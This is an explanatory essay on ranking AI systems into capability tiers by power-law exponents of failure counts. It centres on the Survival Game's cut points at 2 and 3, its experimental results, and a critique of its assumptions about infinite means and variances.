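# Sorting AI systems into capability tiers by power-law exponents

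## Power laws, exponents and capability tiers

Some evaluations let an AI system attempt a task repeatedly and count the failures before its first success. Across many tasks, larger counts often become rarer roughly according to a power law, a formula whose exponent measures how quickly they do so. The evaluator assigns the system a tier by comparing the exponent with thresholds fixed in advance. *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposed the main example, the Survival Game, which has three levels with boundaries at exponents of 2 and 3. Long before this, researchers used power laws to describe the sizes of cities, earthquakes and fortunes.

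### Failure counts and power laws

A system's failure count on a task is the number of wrong attempts it makes before its first correct one, so a system that succeeds on its eighth attempt has a failure count of 7. The distribution of these counts across a set of tasks is how often each value occurs. A hundred tasks might give sixty zeros (tasks solved on the first attempt), a dozen ones, various values up to 50, and a single 4,000.

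An average is a poor summary of a list like that. The one task with 4,000 failures adds 40 to the average by itself, although the other ninety-nine tasks each took 50 failures or fewer. So it makes sense to look at the shape of the distribution, especially how quickly large values become rare.

In a power law, the probability of the value x is proportional to x raised to the power minus α:

p(x) = C · x^(−α)

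Here α is the exponent and C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A failure count of 100 is a hundred times rarer than one of 10 when α = 2, and a thousand times rarer when α = 3. Because a larger exponent means that long runs of failure are rarer, evaluators read it as a sign of a better system.

Under a power law, probability falls by the same factor from 10 to 100, from 100 to 1,000, and from 1,000 to 10,000. Newman shows in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that power laws are the only distributions that keep their shape at every scale. By contrast, when a coin is tossed until it comes up heads, each further tail halves the probability, so a run of 100 tails is about 10^27 times rarer than a run of 10, and nobody will ever see one. If run lengths followed a power law with a small exponent instead, runs of 100 failures would be routine.

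The formula gives infinity at x = 0, so it can't describe the tasks that a system solves on its first attempt. It often fails for small values above zero as well. *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) notes that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, and that more often the law holds only above some minimum value, x_min. The tail of a distribution is the part that covers the large, rare values, and the fitting window is the range of failure counts used to estimate the exponent. Because the exponent describes only the tasks in the tail, a system that solves 95% of its tasks on the first attempt can have exactly the same exponent as one that solves 20%.

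The table below uses Newman's formulas to show how many of a million failure counts reach a given size if the counts follow a power law starting at 1. For simplicity, it treats the counts as continuous. Whole-number counts give somewhat different figures with the same pattern.

| Exponent α | Counts of 10 or more | Counts of 100 or more | Counts of 1,000 or more | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
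| 1.5 | 316,000 | 100,000 | 31,600 | infinite | infinite |
| 2.0 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | infinite | infinite |
| 2.5 | 31,600 | 1,000 | 32 | 3 | infinite |
| 3.0 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 2 | infinite |
| 3.5 | 3,160 | 10 | 0.03 | 1.67 | 2.22 |

### The straight line

Power laws have a simple visual signature. Taking the logarithm of both sides of the formula gives

ln p(x) = ln C − α · ln x

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. So if both axes of a plot are logarithmic, meaning that each equal step along an axis multiplies the value by ten, a power law appears as a straight line. With α = 2 the line falls two steps for every step to the right; with α = 3 it falls three. The coin-tossing distribution, on the same axes, curves downwards ever more steeply.

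Estimating the exponent by fitting a line through the plotted points, by hand or by computer, can give the wrong value. Newman tried a computer fit on a million random numbers he had generated from a power law with α = 2.5. The fitted line gave 2.26, with a stated error of only 0.02. Maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed data most probable, gave 2.500.

### Why the boundaries fall at 2 and 3

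The last two columns of the table contain the reason why anyone would single out 2 and 3. To get the mean of a distribution, one multiplies each value by its probability and adds up the results. For a continuous power law that starts at x_min, this is an integral from x_min to infinity:

mean = ∫ x · C · x^(−α) dx = C · ∫ x^(1−α) dx = C/(2−α) · [x^(2−α)], taken between x_min and infinity

Whether the mean is finite depends on how x^(2−α) behaves as x grows. If α is 2.5, the term is x^(−0.5), which shrinks to zero, so the mean is finite. If α is 1.5, the term is x^(0.5), which grows without limit, so the mean is infinite. At exactly α = 2, the last expression divides by zero, but the integral is then that of 1/x, which is a logarithm and also grows without limit, though slowly. The mean is therefore finite only when α is above 2, in which case it equals x_min · (α−1)/(α−2).

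We can split the integral for the mean into tenfold ranges of counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on). At α = 2, every range adds the same amount to the mean, and there are infinitely many ranges, so the total is infinite. At α = 2.5, each range adds about a third as much as the previous one, so the total is finite. At α = 1.5, each range adds about three times as much as the previous one, so the rarest failures dominate the total.

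The variance measures how widely values spread around their mean. It equals the mean of x² minus the square of the mean, so the integral now contains one more factor of x:

mean of x² = C · ∫ x^(2−α) dx = C/(3−α) · [x^(3−α)], taken between x_min and infinity

By the same reasoning, the mean of x² is finite only when α is above 3. Failure counts are whole numbers, so an exact calculation would use a sum instead of an integral, but both are finite for the same exponents. Newman also gives the general rule that the mean of x^m is finite only when m is smaller than α − 1.

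Any finite list of failure counts has a finite average, but when the power law's mean is infinite, that average tends to keep growing as the list gets longer. Newman derives a rough rule that the largest of n values grows in proportion to n^(1/(α−1)), which is n² at α = 1.5. The worst failure count will then be about 10,000 among 100 tasks and about a million among 1,000 tasks. That single task adds about 100 to the average in the smaller set and about 1,000 in the larger one. At α = 3.5 the worst counts would be about 6 and 16, and no single task affects the average much. When α is between 2 and 3, the average settles as the data accumulate, but the calculated variance does not.

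### The same boundaries at 1 and 2

Some papers put these boundaries at 1 and 2. They aren't disagreeing about the mathematics. They attach the exponent to a different curve, the probability that a value is at least x, which one gets by adding up p(x) over everything from x upwards:

P(X ≥ x) = (x/x_min)^(−(α−1))

This is also a power law, but its exponent is α − 1. For example, in the table's row for α = 2.5, each tenfold step to the right divides the number of counts by about 32, which is 10^1.5.

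Work on insurance and financial risk usually quotes the exponent of this second curve. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) does so, and therefore gives an infinite mean when the exponent is 1 or less and an infinite variance when it is 2 or less. Some AI papers do the same. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) studies pass@k, the share of problems that a language model solves at least once in k attempts, and fits a power law to the share still unsolved. A problem unsolved after k attempts has a failure count of at least k, so this is the second curve. The paper too calls the exponent α, and it derives an infinite mean number of attempts when α is below 1. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses b for what is in effect the same quantity.

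An exponent of 1.5 means an infinite mean if it belongs to the probability of a single value, but a finite mean and an infinite variance if it belongs to the probability of reaching or exceeding a value. On a scale with three tiers, mixing up the two conventions would confuse the bottom tier with the middle one. Software can cause the same mistake. Newman's maximum likelihood formula and the Hill estimator, the standard tool in finance, perform practically the same calculation, except that Newman's adds 1 at the end, so two analysts can correctly get 2.4 and 1.4 from the same data. Below, α always belongs to the probability of a single value, and an exponent from the other convention needs 1 added to it.

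### From an exponent to a tier

A tier is a discrete capability label that a system receives based on its exponent, and a cut point is the preset exponent value at which one tier ends and the next begins. Newman's exponents for phenomena unrelated to AI illustrate how a cut point groups values. He gives 1.80 for the intensity of wars, 1.94 for the frequency of American family names, 2.09 for the net worth of the richest Americans and 2.40 for visits to websites. A cut point at 2 puts wars and family names in the lower tier and net worth and websites in the upper one, although the exponent for net worth is closer to the one for family names (a difference of 0.15) than to the one for websites (0.31).

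Someone also has to name the tiers. In school testing, policymakers can settle the number of categories, their labels and a general definition of each before anyone has picked a method for locating the boundaries, as Zieky and Perie explain in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*. For AI, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which run from "emerging" to "superhuman" and refer to percentiles of human performance. A name like "superhuman" conveys much more than a number would. In *Setting Passing Scores*, Cizek (1996) quotes the measurement theorist Michael Kane's distinction between the passing score, which is a point on a scale, and the performance standard, which is the level of competence that point is supposed to represent. An exponent of 3 is a point on a scale, so claiming that it represents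 a standard such as "reliable enough to work without supervision" requires an argument.

Finally, a tier suggests that the systems on either side of the boundary differ in kind. People who set boundaries sometimes believe this, but not always. Cizek describes "state models", which assume that a person either has a competence or lacks it, and "continuum models", which treat competence as a matter of degree that the passing score divides artificially. Much of medicine works on the second basis. *Non-linear relationships in clinical research* (Chesnaye, van Diepen and colleagues, 2024) mentions that doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease when a measure of filtration falls below 60. But a kidney with a reading of 59 filters almost as well as one with a reading of 61.

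The mean of a power law is finite when the exponent α is above 2 and infinite when it is 2 or below, but crossing 2 barely changes how often long failures occur. For a power law that starts at 1, the probability of 100 or more failures is 0.95% at α = 2.01 and 1.05% at α = 1.99. Anyone who treats a cut point at 2 as a difference in kind is relying on the mean, and has to explain why the mean is the right measure.

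An evaluator who wants to place a coding model in a tier has to make several decisions before she has an exponent to classify. She has to choose the tasks, because a set of beginners' exercises will produce different failure counts from a set of bugs in large programs. She also has to define an attempt, which could be a fresh answer from the model, in which case the model may repeat the same mistake many times, or the next entry in a ranked list of candidate answers, which is how Zhan and colleagues count. Finally, she has to decide what to record if the model runs out of attempts before it solves a task.

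To fit the exponent, the evaluator chooses which range of failure counts to include and which estimator to use, such as a fitted line or maximum likelihood. Only tasks whose counts fall inside that range contribute to the estimate, so the sample is smaller than the benchmark suggests. If the model solves 900 of 1,000 tasks on the first attempt, at most 100 remain. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, argues that evaluators have considerable freedom in interpreting a score and proposes that they justify and report such decisions on an "evaluation card".

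The cut points still have to be chosen. Two natural candidates are the exponents above which the mean and the variance become finite, and using only those two gives a scale with three tiers. Newman's general rule gives further candidates. The mean of x³, which is used in the usual measure of how lopsided a distribution is, is finite only above α = 4, and the mean of x⁴ only above α = 5.

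## The Survival Game, a three-level scale with cut points at 2 and 3

The Survival Game uses only the first two of these candidates, 2 and 3, and names its three tiers Limited, Capable and Autonomous. Zhan and colleagues published it in February 2025 as a test meant to apply equally to people, animals and machines. They started from natural selection. A species facing a new problem can survive only a limited number of failed attempts, so Zhan and colleagues treat fewer failures as a sign of greater intelligence.

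Zhan, the lead author, was then finishing a doctorate at Tsinghua University on search engines and recommendation systems. These produce ranked lists, and the test treats every AI system as if it did the same. On his website, which lists the paper as a preprint, he describes his goal as a unified theory of intelligence, comparable to the theory of gravitation that covers both apples and planets. That goal helps explain why the paper applies one scale to handwritten digits, shopping recommendations and French law.

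### The Infinity Assumption

An obvious difficulty with a scale based on infinite means and variances is that no real system fails infinitely often. Even a monkey typing at random would eventually produce the works of Shakespeare, because the number of possible texts of that length is finite. Zhan and colleagues use this example to argue that eventual success does not prove capability, since the monkey succeeds only by trying possibilities blindly, which would take an impractical number of attempts.

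They therefore introduce the Infinity Assumption. Under this convention, a failure count approaches infinity when it nears the number of attempts needed to blindly try every possibility, and it is finite when it is much smaller. They compare this to treating the Sun as infinitely far away. The distance is finite, but anyone measuring objects on Earth can safely treat the Sun's rays as parallel.

The Survival Game assumes that failure counts are much smaller than exhaustive search would produce. This lets the paper extend the distribution of counts from 0 to infinity, which is necessary because only a distribution with an endless tail can have an infinite mean. The paper doesn't specify how much smaller the counts must be. In practice, the exponent determines a system's level, so nobody has to calculate how many failures exhaustive search would involve.

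### The three levels and human supervision

At the Limited Level (α of 2 or less), the mean and variance of the failure count are both infinite, and Zhan and colleagues conclude that the system can't realistically find solutions on its own. At the Capable Level (α above 2 and up to 3), the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. The system can in principle solve the task, but the number of failures varies so much from case to case that Zhan and colleagues consider autonomous operation risky and want external supervision to continue. At the Autonomous Level (α above 3), both are finite, and the system may operate without external supervision.

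Zhan and colleagues use "supervision" to mean both checking a system's output before relying on it and supplying the correct answers from which it learns. They argue that a system at the Autonomous Level finds correct solutions easily enough to use them as its own training material. This resembles reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and updates itself on the results. Their summary on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and papers, goes further on checking and says the level means "no human oversight needed".

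A finite mean and variance of the failure count don't imply that a system can work without a supervisor. The count ends at the first correct attempt, so someone or something has to recognize that the attempt is correct. Automatic tests may be enough for a computer program, but a medical diagnosis often has to be checked by the same supervisor the level is supposed to make unnecessary.

A system's failure count can also have finite variance even if the system gets every task wrong on the first attempt. For example, a system whose failure counts follow a power law that starts at 1, with an exponent of 3.5, belongs to the Autonomous Level and averages fewer than two failures per task, but it always fails at least once. If it acts on its first answer and nobody checks it, it will act on a wrong answer every time.

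### From a ranked list to a level

Ideally, an evaluator would check each attempt as the system makes it. But checking something like a long mathematical proof is expensive, so Zhan and colleagues count the failures before the system reaches a reference answer, a solution already known to be correct. (This count can be too high but never too low, since the system may have found another valid solution earlier.) In their experiments they also replace real attempts with a ranking, as follows:

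1. The system receives a question and gives a score to every candidate answer. An image classifier scores each category, a search engine scores each document, and a language model scores each word it knows.
2. The evaluator sorts the candidates from the highest score to the lowest, and treats this list as the order in which the system would try them.
3. She finds the reference answer in the list. Its position minus one is the failure count.
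4. She repeats this for all the questions and plots how often each failure count occurs, with both axes logarithmic.
5. She compares how fast the points fall with how fast x^(−2) and x^(−3) fall.

Suppose a photograph shows a fox, and the classifier's highest scores go to "dog", "wolf", "coyote" and "fox", in that order. The failure count is 3, because the classifier would guess wrong three times before reaching "fox" if it worked its way down the list. In practice, it scores all the categories at once.

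Testing language models requires a further step because most answers contain more than one word. Zhan and colleagues give the model the question and the first n words of an answer that a person wrote, then count how many words the model scores above the person's next word. A 300-word proof yields about 300 failure counts, and for each one the model starts from a correct partial proof. When answers have a fixed format, such as a number or a letter, the model first sees a few solved examples.

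The evaluator can do the last step in two ways. The first is to plot the system's points with the two reference power laws, which are straight lines that divide the plot into three regions, and see where the points fall. The top region is Limited, the middle is Capable and the bottom is Autonomous. The second is to fit a power law to the failure counts between 10 and 100 and compare its exponent with 2 and 3. Zhan and colleagues use this second method when they study the effect of model size.

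These versions can disagree because the region depends on how high a point lies, while the exponent depends on how steeply the points fall. Suppose the dividing lines are x^(−2) and x^(−3), and a system solves 90% of its tasks on the first attempt. Its failure counts on the remaining tasks follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5. The points for 1 to 8 failures then lie in the Autonomous region, those for 9 to about 680 in the Capable region, and the rest in the Limited region. But the fitted exponent places the whole system at the Limited Level.

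If the same system solved nothing on the first attempt, its exponent would still be 1.5, but its points would enter the Limited region at 7 failures. First-attempt successes therefore count somewhat in a system's favor if the evaluator reads the plot, but not if she uses the exponent.

### Results on digits, images, search and recommendation

Zhan and colleagues tested a wide range of systems and placed almost all of them at the Limited Level. The language models they tested date from 2024.

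| Task | Datasets | Systems | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing handwritten digits | MNIST | Linear classifier, multilayer perceptron, convolutional network | Limited, Capable and close to Autonomous, respectively |
| Classifying images | ImageNet-1K | CLIP, MAE in several sizes | Limited |
| Finding an image from a description | MS COCO, Flickr30k | DFN-ViT-L, ConvNeXt-XXL, EVA01-G | Limited, exponents of about 1.7 or below |
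| Searching text | Wikipedia titles, MS MARCO, T2Ranking, FiQA, CQADupStack, Quora | BM25, dense retrieval, cross-encoders | Limited, but close to Capable on Wikipedia titles |
| Recommending products, films, games, books, music and places | Amazon Beauty, MovieLens, Steam, Douban Book, Douban Music, Gowalla | Popularity ranking, GRU4Rec, SASRec, ComiRec | Limited, exponents below 1 |
| Coding | HumanEval, MBPP, CRUXEval | Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-V2, Llama 3 | Mostly Limited, approaching Capable |
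| School mathematics | CMath, GSM8K | The same language models | Limited, far from Capable |
| Competition mathematics | MATH | The same language models | Limited, approaching Capable |
| Answering questions | MMLU-Pro, Natural Questions, TriviaQA | The same language models | Limited, exponents below 1 on MMLU-Pro |
| Writing | Texts from several domains and in nine languages | The same language models | Limited |

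Zhan and colleagues used the digits to check the test itself. They trained a linear classifier, a multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) and a convolutional network, each with ten random seeds, and averaged the results. The first two treat an image as one long row of numbers, while a convolutional network looks at small patches and combines them. Methods that took more account of the structure of images ranked higher, which the researchers regard as evidence that the test works. This evidence is weak, because ordinary accuracy on MNIST ranks the three methods in the same order.

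According to the paper's abstract, AI systems achieve the Autonomous Level in simple tasks, but in the description of the experiment, the convolutional network only "approaches" that region. These labels must come from reading the plot, because a digit's failure count never exceeds 9, which leaves no data for a fit to counts between 10 and 100.

For images and text search, larger models generally came closer to the Capable Level, though in the image tests each increase in size helped less. Zhan and colleagues conclude from the label that when a search engine fails to put the right document first, the document is likely to be at the end of the list, and the user would have to read, in statistical terms, infinitely many irrelevant documents to reach it.

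This is too pessimistic for much of the Limited Level. If failure counts follow a power law that starts at 1 with an exponent of 1.5, about 68% of them are below 10. So when the engine doesn't rank the right document first, it still puts it in the top ten about two times out of three. The mean is infinite because of a minority of searches with very high failure counts, and most users whose first result is wrong would never encounter one.

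The recommendation systems did worst. Zhan and colleagues attribute their low exponents to a lack of information, since these systems see only a user's past behavior and no request. A power law with an exponent below 1 can describe the data only over a limited range, because its probabilities add up to infinity unless the counts have a maximum.

### Results on language

In coding, the largest models had a few points in the Capable region and a long tail in the Limited region. A system with a low exponent and many first-attempt successes would produce the same pattern, as in the 90% example above, so the points in the Capable region don't by themselves show that the exponent is near 2. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the models can't reliably solve even beginners' programming problems by trial and error, and that human supervision is essential.

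The most surprising results are in mathematics. The models came close to the Capable Level on MATH, a collection of competition problems, but were far from it on CMath and GSM8K, which contain school problems. Zhan and colleagues infer that the models "can hardly perform basic addition and subtraction" despite doing much better on hard mathematics, and consider this a significant difference from human intelligence.

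A simpler explanation is that the two sets of problems test the model in different ways. On the school problems, the model has to produce the final number straight after the question, with no room to work it out. On the competition problems, it predicts each word of a long written solution from the correct human-written text up to that point, and many of those words are easy to guess. The experiment therefore can't show which kind of mathematics is harder for the models.

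On question answering, the exponents were below 1 for MMLU-Pro, which uses multiple-choice questions with ten options, and somewhat higher for Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which ask for short factual answers. In writing, every model was at the Limited Level in every domain and language, including on French and Chinese legal codes. Zhan and colleagues chose these codes because the texts are fixed and a model could in principle have memorized them.

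### The projection to 10^26 parameters

Larger language models tended to have larger exponents, and Zhan and colleagues used this to estimate how large a model would have to be to reach the Autonomous Level. They took the Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and fitted an exponent for each. When they plotted the exponents against model size with both axes logarithmic, the points lay roughly on a straight line. Such a line corresponds to the formula

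α = a · N^b

where N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants for a given task. Setting α to 3 and solving for N gives the size at which the line reaches the Autonomous Level:

N = (3/a)^(1/b)

The answers were about 10^18 parameters for structured tasks such as mathematics, law and coding, and about 10^21 for factual questions, patent applications, and medical and academic papers. For general language, represented by a large collection of English web pages, the answer was about 10^26.

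To turn sizes into dates, the paper assumes that one trillion parameters was the largest size anyone could train at the time, and that this limit would double every 18 months along with chip performance. Reaching 10^18 parameters then takes twenty doublings, or 30 years, and 10^26 takes about 47, or 70 years. The paper gives about 40 years for 10^21, although the same arithmetic gives 45.

They also calculated that just loading a model with 10^26 parameters would take 5 × 10^15 Nvidia H100 chips. At $30,000 each, these would cost about 40 million times Apple's market value in February 2025. They add that 10^26 is 100,000 times the number of neurons in all human brains combined. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a parameter is more like a connection between neurons than like a neuron, and each neuron has thousands of connections.

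The largest model in the fit had 7.2 × 10^10 parameters, about 140 times as many as the smallest, and the projection for general language extends the line by a further factor of about 10^15. The projection is sensitive to small changes in the exponents, as an invented example shows. If the exponent is 1.36 for the smallest model and 1.50 for the largest, a line through the two points reaches 3 at about 10^26 parameters. If the smallest model's exponent is 1.33 instead, the line reaches 3 at about 2 × 10^23 parameters, which is lower by a factor of several hundred.

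Zhan and colleagues point out that a straight line may be the wrong shape. It fitted well for coding and factual questions, but on the other tasks the exponents of the larger models began to fall below it. If that continues, they write, the line seriously overestimates how well larger models will do, and the sizes needed are even greater than projected. They kept the straight line as a deliberately optimistic choice because the larger models may have been limited by their data and training methods, which future researchers could improve.

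Progress in training could also make the projection too pessimistic. In a comparison of model families from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, newer models tended to have larger exponents. If the exponent at a given size rises from year to year, the whole line moves up and reaches 3 at a smaller size. The 70-year figure assumes that chips will improve and that training will be good enough to keep large models on the early 2025 line, but it doesn't account for the line moving up.

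### What the levels are supposed to explain

Zhan and colleagues also use the scale to explain why some common training methods work. Training usually means reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the system is. The failure count could serve as a loss, but at the Limited Level its mean is infinite, so there would be no finite average to reduce. In their view, researchers worked around this problem without knowing they had it.

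In hard negative sampling, training penalizes only the k wrong answers that the system scores highest. The paper interprets this as capping the failure count at k, which makes the mean count finite but gives up on the most difficult cases.

Another measure is the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for language models, which the paper interprets as the logarithm of the failure count. The logarithm grows so slowly that its mean is finite for any exponent above 1. For a power law that starts at 1, the mean of ln x is 1/(α−1). At α = 1.5, this mean is 2, while the mean of x is infinite.

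The failure count gives only a lower bound on cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. If that answer is in position r, then r answers, including the correct one, have at least this probability. Since probabilities can't add up to more than 1, the correct answer's probability is at most 1/r, and the cross-entropy is at least ln r. It can be much larger, so a finite mean for ln r doesn't guarantee a finite mean for the cross-entropy.

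The paper applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, which takes more computation the more often a system fails before it finds something to learn from. At the Limited Level, the computation required should be infinite. Yet DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, learned mathematics and coding this way. The paper attributes this success to models approaching the Capable Level in both areas, which fits its results for competition problems. But its results also put the models far from the Capable Level on school problems. By the same reasoning, reinforcement learning should work for competition mathematics and be impractical for elementary arithmetic, which is hard to believe.

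Finally, Zhan and colleagues use self-organized criticality to explain why failure counts follow a power law. This theory from physics describes systems that settle into a stable state in which a tiny disturbance can still set off a change of any size. The standard example is a pile of sand, where one more grain may move nothing or start an avalanche. They argue that human tasks behave similarly. A small change in the facts of a legal case can turn murder into manslaughter, and a small change in a mathematical problem can require an entirely different method.

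In the researchers' sandpile analogy, changing a question is like adding a grain of sand, and the size of the avalanche is how much the correct answer changes. An AI system that has memorized the answers to similar questions must search outwards from those, so it fails more often when the new answer is further away. A system that understood the task would go straight to the answer. The researchers simulated sandpiles in two, three and four dimensions. The avalanche sizes roughly followed power laws, with exponents that increased with the number of dimensions. They liken this increase to the effect of making a model larger.

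The simulation shows that sandpiles produce power laws, which physicists already knew. It contains no AI system, and other processes produce power laws too. Supporting the claim about memorization would require measuring how far the correct answers are from the ones a model has memorized, and checking whether the failure count grows with that distance.

### The claim to objectivity

Zhan and colleagues argue that the Survival Game is an objective test for three reasons. It doesn't define intelligence by similarity to humans. It doesn't prescribe tasks, so researchers can apply it to whatever interests them. It is mathematically well defined and has no hyperparameters, which are settings the analyst has to choose. One reader commented "No more subjectivity" on their Hugging Face summary.

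The claim is strongest for the cut points. Once an evaluator has chosen the mean and the variance as her criteria, the values 2 and 3 follow from the mathematics, and she can't move them to favour a particular system. Most other scales lack this protection, since an evaluator who sets the pass mark at 70% could just as well have chosen 65%.

It is much weaker for the rest of the procedure, which has hyperparameters in the ordinary sense of the word. Somebody chose the range of failure counts used in the fit (10 to 100), the number of solved examples to show the model, and the amount of text before the word it has to predict (1,000 words or more in the writing tests).

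The language tests also reintroduce a comparison with humans, since an attempt counts as correct only if it matches the word a person wrote. Zhan and colleagues consider this appropriate because the models learned to imitate human text. This is reasonable, but a system that wrote well in its own way would get high failure counts. They suggest that even people may fall short of the Autonomous Level on some tasks, but they tested only AI systems, so the scale has no human results for comparison.

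The Survival Game leaves the choice of tasks to researchers. This choice matters most for artificial general intelligence, which Zhan and colleagues would attribute to a system that reaches the Autonomous Level in at least every basic human task. Someone would have to list those tasks, and the mathematics of means and variances doesn't help decide what belongs on the list.

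## Whether an infinite mean or variance can mark a level when attempts are limited

Of all the parts of the Survival Game, the cut points at 2 and 3 have the best claim to objectivity. The case for them is a short argument with three premises:

1. The tail of a system's failure counts is a power law with exponent α.
2. If α is 2 or less, the mean failure count is infinite, and if α is 3 or less, the variance is infinite.
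3. A system whose failure count has an infinite mean or variance can't work without supervision.

If all three premises are true, any system with an exponent of 3 or less needs a supervisor, regardless of the task or who evaluates it. The mathematics is correct for a power law that continues forever, but it may not apply to a real system, which can try only a limited number of answers.

### Data from 10 to 100 and claims about infinity

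Clauset and colleagues write that one can rarely, if ever, be certain that data come from a power law. At most, the observations are consistent with one. That is enough for many purposes, such as estimating how often a system fails between 10 and 100 times, which doesn't depend on how the distribution behaves at a billion failures. But whether the mean is infinite depends entirely on how the distribution behaves at arbitrarily large counts, where nobody has any data.

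In the experiments of Zhan and colleagues, the points lie close to a straight line between 10 and 100 failures and become scattered above 100. Many curves look straight over so short a range. One of the alternatives that Clauset and colleagues list is a power law multiplied by an exponential cutoff, for example

p(x) = C · x^(−α) · e^(−x/10,000)

The extra factor is almost exactly 1 for small counts and makes counts far above 10,000 extremely rare. Newman thinks that the sizes of forest fires may follow a curve of this type. Between 10 and 100, the factor changes the relative frequencies by less than 1% and raises the fitted exponent by about 0.004, which is too little for an evaluator to notice. Yet it makes the mean and variance finite at every exponent. A good fit between 10 and 100 is therefore evidence for an exponent, but almost no evidence that any moment (the mean, the mean of x²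 and so on) is infinite.

### Every count has a maximum

In the Survival Game's experiments, the lists of candidates are finite, so the failure count has an upper limit and there is no need to guess what happens at very large counts. The count can't exceed 9 for the ten digits of MNIST or for a question with ten options, as in MMLU-Pro. A language model that ranks its whole vocabulary might put some irrelevant words above the correct letter, but then the size of the vocabulary sets the limit. For a search engine, the limit is one less than the number of documents it ranks. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the failure count for the next word is at most 99,999.

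A quantity with a maximum can't have an infinite mean or variance. *Bounded Statistics* (2018) gives a one-line proof: if the quantity is rescaled to a value x between 0 and 1, then x^n is never more than 1 for any positive whole number n, so the mean of x^n can't be more than 1. On MNIST, for example, the mean failure count is at most 9 and the variance at most 20.25 for any classifier. Taken literally, the definition of the Autonomous Level (a finite mean and a finite variance) therefore fits every system in these experiments, and would also fit a hypothetical one that always ranks the right answer last.

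The Survival Game's exponents for recommendation systems and for MMLU-Pro are below 1, which is possible only if the counts have a maximum. Without a maximum, a power law with an exponent of 0.8 is not a probability distribution, so it has no mean, finite or infinite. Clauset and colleagues add that fitting a power law with an exponent below 1 requires a different maximum likelihood formula.

A system that produces a fresh answer each time, instead of working through a list, can repeat the same mistake indefinitely, so nothing in the task limits the number of failures. But whoever pays for the attempts will stop at some point. If they stop after k failures, no count can exceed k, and the mean is finite for the same reason that Zhan and colleagues give for hard negative sampling.

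### Nothing jumps at 2 or 3

The cut points might still be useful if the mean or variance of a limited count changed abruptly there. Suppose that failure counts follow a continuous power law from 1 up to a maximum B. The integrals for the mean are the same as before, except that they stop at B, and for any exponent other than 1 or 2 they give

mean = (α−1)/(α−2) · (1 − B^(2−α)) / (1 − B^(1−α))

At α = 2 the mean is ln B divided by (1 − 1/B). With B = 100,000, roughly the size of a language model's vocabulary, the mean is 19.5 at α = 1.9, 11.5 at α = 2.0 and 7.5 at α = 2.1. The variance similarly falls across the other cut point, from about 37 at α = 2.9 to 19 at α = 3.0 and 11 at α = 3.1.

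These figures may depend on how the calculation handles the maximum, so the table applies three treatments to a power law that starts at 1. In the formula above, runs longer than the maximum don't occur. In the second treatment, they do occur, but an evaluator who stops after 100,000 failures records each of them as 100,000. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) provides the third, for quantities such as war casualties, which vary enormously but can't exceed the world's population. Anyone who ignores such a remote limit will conclude from the data that the mean is infinite, although it can't be. The paper's method stretches the scale so that the maximum moves to infinity, fits an ordinary tail to the stretched values, and converts back to find the true mean, called the "shadow mean".

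| Exponent α | Mean if no run exceeds 100,000 | Mean if the evaluator stops at 100,000 | Mean by the method of Taleb and Cirillo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 36.0 | 46.0 | 41.9 |
| 1.9 | 19.5 | 22.6 | 21.1 |
| 2.0 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| 2.1 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| 2.2 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The values in every column fall smoothly as the exponent passes 2. If anything, the improvement is greater inside the Limited Level than at its boundary. In the first column, the mean falls by 46% between 1.8 and 1.9, by 41% between 1.9 and 2.0, and by 35% between 2.0 and 2.1.

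Newman instead interprets an infinite mean as a warning about averages. If one repeated an experiment many times, the average would occasionally be huge, so a single average is a poor guide to the next one. This interpretation is sensible and applies to limited counts too, but the average is about equally unreliable on both sides of the cut point at α = 2. For an average of 1,000 counts, each capped at 100,000, the standard error is about 83% of the mean at α = 1.9, 87% at α = 2.0 and 83% at α = 2.1.

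### Infinity as a stand-in for unaffordable cost

Zhan and colleagues can reply with the Infinity Assumption, in which infinity only stands for a cost that nobody could afford.

There is a precedent in the study of financial risk, where Chen and Wang defend models with an infinite mean even though the total amount of money in the world is finite. They say these models often fit the data better and give useful insights into risk. In the convention used here, they report exponents of about 1.6 to 1.7 for losses from nuclear accidents and about 1.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. One can always impose a maximum on the model, but they warn that the results may then vary or even mislead.

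The mean of a power law with a maximum does depend on that maximum. At α = 1.9, the mean is 9.0 if the maximum is 1,000, 19.5 if it is 100,000, and 36 if it is 10 million. This is less of a problem for a ranked list than for a wildfire, because the evaluator knows exactly how long the list is. When a model with an infinite mean can't be ruled out, Chen and Wang recommend using statistics based on the order of the observations, such as the median, instead of averages. Their advice is a reason to avoid the mean, so the point where the mean becomes finite is an odd choice for the scale's lowest boundary.

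The Infinity Assumption also conflicts with the exponent rule meant to implement it. The assumption treats a failure count as finite if it is much smaller than the number of failures in an exhaustive search. A blind search through a list of 100,000 candidates fails about 50,000 times on average. A system with an exponent of 1.9 averages 19.5 failures, which is surely "much smaller". Its mean is therefore finite under the assumption but infinite under the exponent rule, which puts the system at the Limited Level.

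The same comparison shows how much the Limited Level covers. In a blind search, the right answer is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, so all failure counts are equally common. On a logarithmic plot this is a horizontal line, which has an exponent of 0. Zhan and colleagues call the performance of most AI systems "comparable to brute-force enumeration", but a system can do far better than that and still have an exponent below 2:

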